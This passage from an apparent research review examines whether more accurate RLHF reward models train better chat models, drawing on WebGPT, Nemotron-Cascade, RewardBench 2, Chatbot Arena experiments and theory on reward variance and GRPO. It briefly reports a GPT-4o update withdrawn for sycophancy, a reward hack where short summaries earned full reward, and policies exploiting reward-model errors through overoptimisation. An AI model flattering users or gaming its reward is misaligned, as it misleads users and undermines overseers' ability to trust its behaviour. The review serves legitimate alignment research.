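The validation model accurately predicted how often people would prefer WebGPT's best-of-n answers to single answers from the same model, for n up to 64. At n = 64, people preferred the best-of-n answer 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues expected the predictions to become too optimistic at much larger n, because selection would eventually exploit the validation model's errors too.

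With the validation model, researchers could measure effects that would have been expensive to detect with human raters. Doubling the number of human demonstrations used to train WebGPT raised its score from the validation model by about 0.13, which corresponds to being preferred about 53% of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split would take roughly 1,000 human comparisons.

Nakano and colleagues limited their claim to policies that had not been trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. The human test they reported covered only best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did. The team stopped training its 175-billion-parameter model at a KL divergence of about 12, while best-of-64 reaches at most 3.2. The original and validation reward models had learned from the same kind of answers, so both were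 probably less reliable on the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning can produce.

This limits how far the WebGPT result applies to Llama 2. Meta's rejection-sampling fine-tuning is close to the case WebGPT tested, although repeated rounds can move a model further than a single selection. Once Meta added PPO, it had to rely more on GPT-4 and human raters as checks.

### What developers measure now

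Developers still use accuracy to choose reward models, but recent reports judge chat models mainly by testing them directly. Few laboratories publish enough detail to show how they make these decisions, so evidence about their practice is limited.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) describe training models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They chose a reward model mainly by its RewardBench score. Those they built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored from 92.0 with 7 billion parameters to 95.2 with 72 billion, and they used a 72-billion-parameter reward model for training. In their experience, reward models with low RewardBench scores usually gave poor results, but the highest scorer did not always produce the best chat model. They attributed this to flaws in the benchmark and random variation in RLHF, and noted that researchers had not agreed on a better benchmark.

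They tested their trained models on a range of tasks, including Arena Hard and IFEval, which uses a program to check whether an answer follows precise instructions. The table shows their 8-billion-parameter model's scores before RLHF, directly after it and at the end of all training.

| Test | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard (chat, judged by a model) | 70.0 | 90.1 | 87.9 |
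| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.8 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 56.7 | 67.2 | 71.1 |

Training on the reward model's scores raised the Arena Hard result by about 20 points but lowered IFEval by about 21. A developer who ran only one of these tests would have misjudged the result of the other. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute the IFEval drop to overlap between the RLHF prompts and IFEval's prompts, and to a conflict between the qualities people like and what strict instructions require.

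A second stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers for passing automatic checks, recovered the lost performance. But in an early version of that stage, a badly written summary could earn full reward just by staying under 300 words, and the model's results on chat quality got worse. Checkable tasks therefore can't replace a measure of general quality, even though their results are easier to trust.

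The team used the reward model trained on human preferences in only the first of five reinforcement-learning stages. The other four covered precise instructions, mathematics, coding and software engineering, where programs or other specialised methods supplied the reward. The team also removed mathematics prompts from RLHF because including them had lowered the score on AIME 2025 by 2%. Reward-model accuracy can therefore be a proxy for only part of the final result in a model trained this way.

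Some developers have also replaced the reward model with a language model that grades answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) first measures how accurately such judges choose between answers, then uses them to train chat models and tests those models. It calls this second step a "natural stress test" because training can amplify even small biases in the scoring. But the two benchmarks used to test the chat models also grade answers against rubrics, so a weakness common to rubric-based grading could go unnoticed.

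Agreement with human votes still matters for judging rewards. *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes that most reward-model benchmarks favour questions with objective answers, and treats tests based on votes from public chatbot arenas as a critical sign of whether a model matches what users want. For the project, people also labelled pairs of answers to general questions and writing tasks. This is the kind of accuracy test Meta used, but with more attention to which preferences the test pairs represent.

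Testing a chat model directly can also miss problems. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic (too eager to agree with users and flatter them). According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the updated model had generally done well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

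Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimated that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before release, including capability and safety tests, expert reviews, time spent using the model and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had sensed that something was wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. OpenAI believed that its changes to training had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably made the problem worse. The users' ratings and the experts' impressions were both human judgements of the same model, but they conflicted.

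## Do more accurate reward models train better chat models?

A more accurate reward model usually gives better results when it is used to pick the best of several finished answers. When reward models are used for training, very inaccurate ones harm the chat model, but among reasonably good ones, accuracy is a poor predictor of which will train the best chat model. This evidence comes from side-by-side experiments of a kind the Llama 2 team did not report. Most of them cover fewer than twenty reward models, so a single unusual one can change the conclusion.

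### The dispute in 2024

Three teams tested in 2024 whether more accurate reward models train better chat models, and they reached different conclusions. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a positive but weak relationship. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten took a turn as the gold reward model, in place of human judges, while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes for it, which gave 90 pairs.

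For each pair, the team measured the substitute's accuracy, meaning how often it ranked two answers as the gold model did. They then optimised a policy against the substitute and calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{sub}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is the average gold score of a policy's answers, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and $\pi_{\text{sub}}$ and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ are the policies optimised against the substitute and the gold model with the same settings. A share of 1 means that optimising against the substitute raised the gold score as much as optimising against the gold model did, and 0 means that it did not raise the score.

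The correlation between accuracy and the share of gain was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The most accurate substitute often did not produce the best policy. The team gave it 1 point when its policy ranked first, 1/2 when it ranked second, 1/3 when it ranked third, and so on. Its average score was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with an expected 0.31 for picking one of the nine substitutes at random.

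To see what relationship to expect, Wen and colleagues assumed that a substitute's score is true quality plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and quality. The reward model then ranks two random answers correctly with probability $A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/180°$, and its pick from N answers brings $\rho$ times the gain that a perfect reward model would bring. Putting these together gives

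$$\text{share of gain} = \sin\big(180° \times (A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

| Accuracy against true quality | Share of the possible best-of-N gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

If a reward model's errors were independent noise, raising its accuracy from 60% to 70% would nearly double the benefit of best-of-N, while raising it from 80% to 90% would add less than a fifth. Real reward models did not follow this pattern, and some with similar accuracy led to quite different policies. With one gold model, the true quality of the selected answers hardly fell as N grew, but with another, trained on data with 15% of its labels flipped, quality eventually fell for nearly every proxy reward model. Independent noise cannot cause such a fall, so those proxies must have overrated particular kinds of answer.

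The correlation also depended on the pairs used to measure accuracy. For best-of-N on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation (which compares only the order of the models) of 0.61 with the results, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on ordinary chat pairs. Under PPO, the two figures were 0.15 and 0.19, so matching the subject no longer helped. Accuracy on pairs of excellent and middling answers correlated best with PPO results, while accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers correlated best with best-of-N results. PPO optimizes the policy more strongly, so its later answers are probably closer to the top of the quality range. Calibration, which measures whether a reward model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right, had almost no relation to the results of either method.

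Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better language models than highly accurate ones. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and saved versions from different points in training, with accuracies from 44% to 77%. They then used these with PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of small language models, to answer ambiguous factual questions. For all three qualities, a reward model of intermediate accuracy gave the best results.

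This is weak evidence of a paradox. The most accurate reward models were right only 69% to 77% of the time. Three other reward models, with accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, judged the answers, and no people rated them. Judges that are wrong so often may not detect whether a better reward model produced better answers. Looking only at the single best run also makes a paradox more likely to appear, because if ten reward models were equally good for training, the most accurate would come first only one time in ten. Chen and colleagues did not report a correlation between accuracy and chat model quality, so accuracy may still have been a useful guide even though the most accurate reward model did not produce the best chat model.

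### The experiment with human voters

The third team had people judge the chat models, and its results suggested that more accurate reward models train better ones. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine well-known reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The chat model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each prompt, the team paired the reward model's highest-scoring answer, as the preferred one, with a randomly chosen other answer, as the rejected one. The team then trained a copy of the chat model on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without further scoring by the reward model.

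The nine trained chat models and some unmodified Llama models were on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which. The table compares the resulting Arena scores with each reward model's accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human votes, excluding ties.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Arena score of trained chat model | 95% interval |
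|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 59.3% | 1172 | 1163–1180 |
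| None (starting chat model) | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |

Only the top four reward models clearly improved the chat model. Four others lowered its score slightly, but within the margin of error. Choosing a good reward model made a modest difference. The best and worst resulting chat models were 44 points apart on Arena's Elo scale, which means voters would choose the best one over the worst in about 56% of decided comparisons.

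Frick and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the Arena scores. Of the measures they tried on human votes, accuracy predicted the scores best. The overall accuracies in the table give a similar correlation of 0.71, but it falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which several members of the team had helped build. There is little sign among the other seven reward models that accuracy predicts Arena scores.

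Accuracy on RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores. The team had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the remaining differences between them may have reflected skill at that particular test. The correlation between accuracy on human votes and the Arena scores rose to 0.80 when the team used each reward model's weakest categories of prompt instead of its average. The team suggests that a chat model can exploit any area in which the reward model is weak.

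Accuracy probably predicted Arena scores partly because it reflected voters' taste in style. When the team corrected the scores for length and formatting, their correlations with accuracy on human votes dropped slightly, but their correlations with accuracy on questions with checkable answers did not change.

### Picking answers and training on scores

DPO, as used in this experiment, is closer to best-of-N than to PPO, because the reward model ranked a fixed set of answers from the starting policy and never scored anything the chat model wrote later. Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N and PPO with the same reward models and found that the reward model's accuracy mattered much more for best-of-N.

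RewardBench 2 tested best-of-N sampling by having 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, instruction following and general chat. The average quality of the answers a reward model chose correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. The reward model's accuracy on factual questions predicted the results best.

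The figure may be lower for stronger chat models. The team had a fairly weak chat model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write the answers because stronger ones got too many of the tasks right. When most of the 16 answers are correct, even a poor reward model will often pick a correct one.

The team then trained the same Tulu model with PPO, using each of 17 reward models in turn, and measured its average score on nine benchmark tasks. The average before PPO was 54.1. The best-of-16 column covers a different set of tasks, so its scores can be compared only with each other.

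| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| As above, but low-scoring | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

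The nine reward models in the first row differed by 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the scores of the chat models trained with them differed by only 1.2 points. The best chat model was trained with a reward model that scored 55.6, near the bottom of the group. Among these nine, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.72 with best-of-16 results and −0.26 with PPO results. Improving a reward model of this kind from 50 to 69 would have helped it select better answers in best-of-16, but would not have produced a better chat model through PPO.

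Accuracy did matter at the low end. The worst reward model picked the correct answer 6% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and training with it cut the chat model's average score from 54.1 to 38.0. The team had deliberately trained some of the low-scoring reward models on flipped preferences. Developers can therefore use accuracy to reject bad reward models, even if they can't use it to rank the good ones.

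The three reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct scored highest of all 17 and were also the best at choosing among 16 Tulu answers. But they were among the worst for PPO, and one raised the chat model's score by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues found the same gap when they repeated the PPO runs with a weaker KL penalty.

They attribute this failure to the reward model and policy having different lineages. The two lineages were closely related, though, since Meta's instruction-tuned model and Tulu both came from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 model. They also found that reward models rank answers from their own lineage somewhat higher than other reward models do, which may contribute to the problem. But the evidence on lineage comes from three reward models, one alternative starting point and one policy. It would be stronger if Tulu-based reward models also failed when used to train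 a Llama policy.

Reward model errors do less harm in best-of-N because the policy never changes. The reward model only has to rank answers that the policy already writes, and a mistake on one prompt doesn't affect the next. In PPO, each update changes the answers that the reward model will score, so a small bias can build up over thousands of steps. Wen and colleagues found a smaller difference between the two methods, even though they ran PPO without a KL penalty. All their reward models shared a starting point with the policy, so differences in lineage could not weaken the PPO correlation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that training also depends on how widely a reward model's scores spread over a policy's answers.

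A strong best-of-N result therefore doesn't guarantee that training will go well. With WorldPM, even the best-of-N results depended on the benchmark used to score the answers.

### Correct choices made for the wrong reasons

When reward models reason before choosing, as RM-R1 does, researchers can check their reasoning as well as their choices. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) first compared two such models with similar accuracy. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the specialised reward model RRM-32B chose correctly on 74.7% of pairs and the general chat model Qwen3-14B on 74.1%. Their accuracies on two other benchmarks also differed by less than a percentage point. The team used each to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model by reinforcement learning. The reward kept rising in both runs, but the chat model's benchmark results collapsed with RRM-32B and improved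 with Qwen3-14B.

The two models differed more in the reasons they gave. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the reward model's explanation matched it. For example, a reward model might prefer a comforting reply because it uses bullet points, when the reference explanation is that it shows empathy. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that did not match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

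The team combined the two checks into a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which both the choice and the reasons are right. For RRM-32B this is 0.747 × 0.41, or about 31%. They also trained their own reward models, rewarding some for correct choices alone and others only when the reasons also matched. The table shows each reward model's accuracy and fidelity on HelpSteer3, and the eight-benchmark average of the chat model trained with it, up from 53.9 before training.

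| Reward model | Accuracy | Fidelity | Chat model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for choices | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, rewarded for choices and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for choices | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, rewarded for choices and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

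Across these six and RRM-32B, Lai and colleagues report that accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated only 0.366 with the chat model's average, while fidelity correlated 0.947. The gap was just as wide on the other two benchmarks. They conclude that accuracy alone is not a good enough measure of a reward model.

Most of the gap comes from the one collapsed run. For the six reward models in the table, the correlation is 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, which is hardly a difference with so few models. Still, a developer relying on accuracy would have had no warning that the RRM-32B run would collapse. But this is one example, and low fidelity may not have caused the collapse.

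Some individual results also fit the theory better than others. Rewarding the 14-billion-parameter model for correct choices lowered its fidelity by 4.4 points, yet the chat model trained with it did slightly better. The 8-billion-parameter model's results fit the theory better. The same training raised its accuracy on pairs from RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but its chat model's average fell by half a point.

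Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the explanations used to train the two reward models with the highest fidelity. That training data may therefore have improved the two models in ways that the fidelity score reflects only because its reference explanations come from the same source. Testing other teams' reward models against reference explanations written by people would show whether fidelity predicts training results more generally.

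### Do larger reward models train better chat models?

Larger reward models tend to be more accurate, so experiments that vary their size are another way to test this. In the R-Align results, increasing the reward model from 8 to 14 billion parameters improved the chat model by 1.0 to 2.0 points for all three kinds of reward model. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 also rose each time.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found a gain of similar size in *Does RLHF Scale?*. With four answers sampled per prompt, PPO raised their chat model's average score from 50.7 to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and to 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one, a difference of 1.2 points. But the smaller reward model gave the better result on AlignBench, a benchmark of Chinese chat.

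Both reward models improved answers more through best-of-N than through training, so PPO did not achieve all the improvement they made possible. Hou and colleagues also found that a reward model gains more from additional prompts than from additional answers to the same prompts, which fits the InstructGPT team's experience with overlapping comparisons. The pattern seems to differ for test data. When Wen and colleagues tested accuracy on five answers per prompt instead of two, the rank correlation with PPO results rose from 0.64 to 0.67, but most of that advantage disappeared once they counted the cost of labelling the extra answers.

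Larger reward models did not consistently produce chat models that human voters preferred. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, the chat model trained with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model had an Arena score 31 points higher than the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version. The smaller reward model was also about one point more accurate at predicting human votes. The chat model trained with the 70-billion-parameter Athene reward model beat the one trained with the 8-billion-parameter version by 7 points, well within the margin of error. The largest of the nine reward models, with 340 billion parameters, produced the chat model with the lowest Arena score. Reward models from different developers also differ in training data and method, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size, but the InternLM2 pair shows that a larger reward model can fail to help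 even within one family.

Larger reward models may help partly because they are less swayed by superficial features. Nemotron-Cascade trained chat models with reward models of different sizes and tested them on Arena Hard with and without style control. The chat model trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model wrote longer answers. A judge that favors long answers would make a small reward model look better than it is, so the style-controlled score gives a fairer comparison.

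### How much can a few reward models show?

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes a confident claim from a small sample. The team built pairs of answers that were both good in general, but only one answer in each pair met a particular user's needs. The best reward model they tested picked that answer about 76% of the time. They then used six reward models with best-of-16 and PPO on a very small chat model (0.5 billion parameters), and had a larger language model judge its answers against each user's needs.

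They describe the link between their benchmark and these results as strong. The rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. A random ordering of the six reward models would match the best-of-N results at least this well a third of the time, and the PPO results a quarter of the time. Older personalised benchmarks had lower rank correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14, but six reward models are too few to distinguish these figures reliably.

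Ma and colleagues compared six reward models, and that small number limits what their study can show about how accuracy relates to training results. They defend their rankings by noting that each model's accuracy was measured on about a thousand pairs, which makes it precise to within roughly three points. Testing on more pairs would make each accuracy more precise, but there would still be only six models to compare.

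The next table gives an approximate 95% interval for each study's correlation, calculated with Fisher's transformation, a standard formula that depends on the number of reward models. The formula assumes roughly normal data, so the intervals are only a rough guide for the smallest studies.

| Study | Reward models | Method | Judge | Correlation | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Benchmarks | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
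| Malik and colleagues, well-matched group | 9 | PPO | Benchmarks | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Benchmarks | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues, fidelity | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Benchmarks | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Language model | 0.37 | −0.6 to 0.9 |

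Only the first row, which covers best-of-N, gives a precise estimate of the correlation. The intervals for training overlap so much that the studies may not disagree. A true correlation of 0.4, for instance, would fit every training row except the one for fidelity, which measures something other than accuracy. The human-vote result is probably somewhat too high, because Frick and colleagues tried many measures and reported the one that worked best.

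A single extreme reward model can dominate these figures. Across all 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, the RewardBench 2 score correlates with the training result at 0.72. The correlation drops to 0.21 without one model that picked the correct answer 6% of the time. In the R-Align study, by contrast, one collapsed run made accuracy look less useful.

The spread in accuracy among the reward models matters for a similar reason. The 113 in the best-of-N experiment ranged from poor to excellent, while Frick and colleagues deliberately chose nine strong ones, and those in the R-Align study differed by less than four points on HelpSteer3. If a set of reward models shows a correlation of 0.87, a subset whose accuracies are a third as spread out would show a correlation of about 0.5, given the same underlying relationship and the same random variation in the results. Developers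 usually choose between reward models that are close in accuracy, so the lower figure is closer to what they would see.

Only one of these studies used human judges. Benchmarks with checkable answers are consistent, but they can miss qualities that developers use RLHF to improve, such as tone. Language-model judges assess those qualities but may share the reward models' biases. Ma and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of their benchmark pairs. But in each pair, one answer was written to meet the user's needs and the other to ignore them, which makes them much easier to tell apart than 16 attempts by the same small chat model.

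A big developer could afford a larger study with human voters. Detecting a true correlation of 0.4 with 80% probability takes about 47 reward models, each used to train its own chat model. If each chat model appeared in about 2,000 comparisons, as in the Chatbot Arena experiment, the study would need roughly 48,000 votes, less than a fifth as many as Meta's annotators produced for Llama 2 in their busiest week.

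## Why can accuracy rise while the chat model does not improve?

Accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong, but not which answers it gets wrong or how far apart its scores are. Both affect what a policy learns, so a reward model can become more accurate without producing a better chat model. Developers also usually measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but the policy's answers keep changing during training.

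Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, where A is the best and C the worst. One reward model ranks them B, A, C and another ranks them A, C, B. Each gets two of the three pairs right, so both are 67% accurate. A developer who generates all three answers and keeps the highest-scoring one gets B with the first reward model and A, the best answer, with the second.

The second reward model is not better for every purpose, though. In the table, A has a true quality of 1.0, B 0.9 and C 0. The table also includes a case where the developer generates only two different answers, with every pair equally likely.

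| Ranking | Accuracy | Quality of the best of three | Average quality of the best of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 67% | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| A, C, B | 67% | 1.0 | 0.67 |

The first reward model misranks two good answers, which lowers the quality of the chosen answer by at most 0.1. The second model's error lowers it by 0.9, but only when A is missing from the sample. Which error does more harm therefore depends on how the developer uses the scores.

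### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can train slowly

According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy slowly if its scores are nearly equal, because reinforcement learning responds to the gaps between scores. The relevant measure is reward variance, the average squared difference between each score and the mean score across the policy's answers to one prompt.

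PPO belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average score fastest. A small policy shows why the gaps matter. Each answer $i$ has its own parameter $\theta_i$, and the softmax function turns these parameters into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

The average score is $\bar r = \sum_i \pi_i r_i$. A small increase in $\theta_i$ raises $\pi_i$ at the rate $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ and lowers every other probability $\pi_j$ at the rate $\pi_i\pi_j$. The effect on the average score is therefore

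$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j\neq i}\pi_i\pi_j r_j = \pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

The gradient on an answer is its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. The table shows this gradient for answers A, B and C when the policy gives each a probability of one third.

| Scores for A, B and C | Accuracy | Reward variance | Gradient on A |
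|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.01, 0, −0.01 | 100% | 0.00007 | 0.0033 |
| 1, −1, 0 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The reward model in the last row ranks B and C in the wrong order, yet it pushes the policy towards A 100 times as hard as the perfectly accurate model above it. More generally, the squared gradients add up to $\sum_i \pi_i^2(r_i-\bar r)^2$. No probability exceeds 1, so this sum can't exceed the reward variance, $\sum_i \pi_i(r_i-\bar r)^2$. Every gradient must therefore be close to zero when the variance is close to zero.

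The paper's main theorem extends this to language models that write one token at a time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

where the average covers the training prompts and the variance is that of the starting policy. A thousandfold reduction in variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's score. The proof also has to show that a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly, and it assumes exact gradients and extremely small training steps. Because the theorem gives only a minimum, high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

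A second theorem covers simple policies like the one above. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly, and an almost entirely inaccurate one that trains it quickly because it scores a single good answer much higher than everything else. Accuracy alone therefore can't guarantee fast training, though the theorem doesn't show that such extreme cases are common in practice.

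The researchers then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models, using the existing reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. Five of the reward models differed in how many of their training prompts were paired with Pythia's own answers. The remaining prompts were paired with answers from other language models, taken from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model used the gold model's scores, moved closer together but kept in the same order. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before training Pythia.

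| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

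Across the first six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in the gold score after one pass through the prompts. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These figures depend heavily on the squeezed reward model. The five ordinary reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's answers, so those five can't show which of the two mattered. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the less accurate reward models raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell, which is overoptimisation, so higher variance helps most when training is short.

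Wide score gaps also don't help if the reward model ranks answers wrongly. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy tested, and training against it raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the gold score as much. The best reward model also differed between policies, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical answers but nearly identical scores to another's. This could explain some of the failures that Malik and colleagues attributed to differences in lineage.

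### Does normalising the scores remove the problem?

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and rescales their scores:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

For a group containing one each of A, B and C, scores of 1, 0 and −1 are rescaled to 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and so are scores of 0.01, 0 and −0.01. The flat reward model therefore no longer has a disadvantage in this example, and the theorem no longer describes the training because it assumes the scores are not rescaled.

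The rescaling helps only if small score gaps reflect real differences in quality. If the three answers are equally good and the gaps of 0.01 are errors, GRPO trains on those errors as strongly as on the large gaps of another prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 0.02 means that people would prefer the higher-scored answer only 50.5% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the gap, which shows how weak that preference is.

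*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports that multiplying the scores by a constant did not change its results in preliminary tests. The researchers suggest that when variance is low, gradients estimated from a few samples may be mostly noise, and that larger scores amplify the noise too. They expect sampling more answers per prompt could help. Training the same policy on the squeezed gold scores with and without the division would be a clearer test of GRPO.

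Normalising the scores has not made accuracy a reliable guide either. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) subtracted the mean from the scores in every training batch and divided them by their standard deviation. Accuracy still predicted the results poorly, and they report similar findings with GRPO.

### Some mistakes do no harm, and some help

The gradient formula also shows which scoring mistakes matter. Shang and colleagues apply it to a policy with five possible answers to one prompt. The best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and three bad ones −1 each. In the hardest case they simulate, the policy initially gives the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50%, and each bad one 15%. The table shows the gradients at the start of training, first with correct scores and then with the mediocre answer wrongly scored −1.

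| | Correct scores | Mediocre answer scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.00 | −0.90 |
| Gradient on the best answer | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Gradient on the mediocre answer | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Gradient on each bad answer | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With correct scores, training pushes the mediocre answer up eight times as hard as the best one, because the policy gives it ten times as often. The best answer's probability falls at first, even though its gradient is positive. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average score approaches 0.8 and progress almost stops, because the best answer is too rare to affect training much. With the wrong score, the policy moves directly towards the best answer.

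Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by correct scores can be as long as one likes if the best answer starts out rare enough. They classify mistakes by their effect on training:

| Mistake | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a bad answer above the best one | Harmful | Training moves the policy towards the bad answer |
| Giving a common bad answer a middling score | Harmful | The policy can get stuck on it |
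| Wrongly scoring an answer, other than the best, below the policy's average | Harmless | Training does not favour the answer |
| Wrongly scoring an answer the policy almost never gives | Harmless | The gradient is proportional to its probability |
| Scoring a common mediocre answer too low | Can help | The policy doesn't get stuck on it |

The second reward model in the opening example ranked B last. It could therefore train a policy faster than a perfect reward model if B were common, A were rare and C's score were also low. But ranking B last also made it worse at choosing the better of two responses.

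These categories depend on conditions that a developer can't always check. A mistake on a rare answer is guaranteed to be harmless only for a limited training time, and the longer the training, the rarer the answer has to be. Language models also share parameters across answers, so when the best and mediocre answers are similar, training that favours one can raise the probability of both. Rewarding a mediocre answer may therefore help the model reach the best one.

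Shang and colleagues saw a real language model get stuck in this way. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting instructions at once, one of which it already followed much more often than the other. When each satisfied instruction earned half the reward, the policy learned only the easier one. When only answers that satisfied both earned a reward, the policy learned both in about half the runs. In the other runs it learned neither, probably because it rarely produced a fully correct answer to learn from.

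### Harm-aware accuracy

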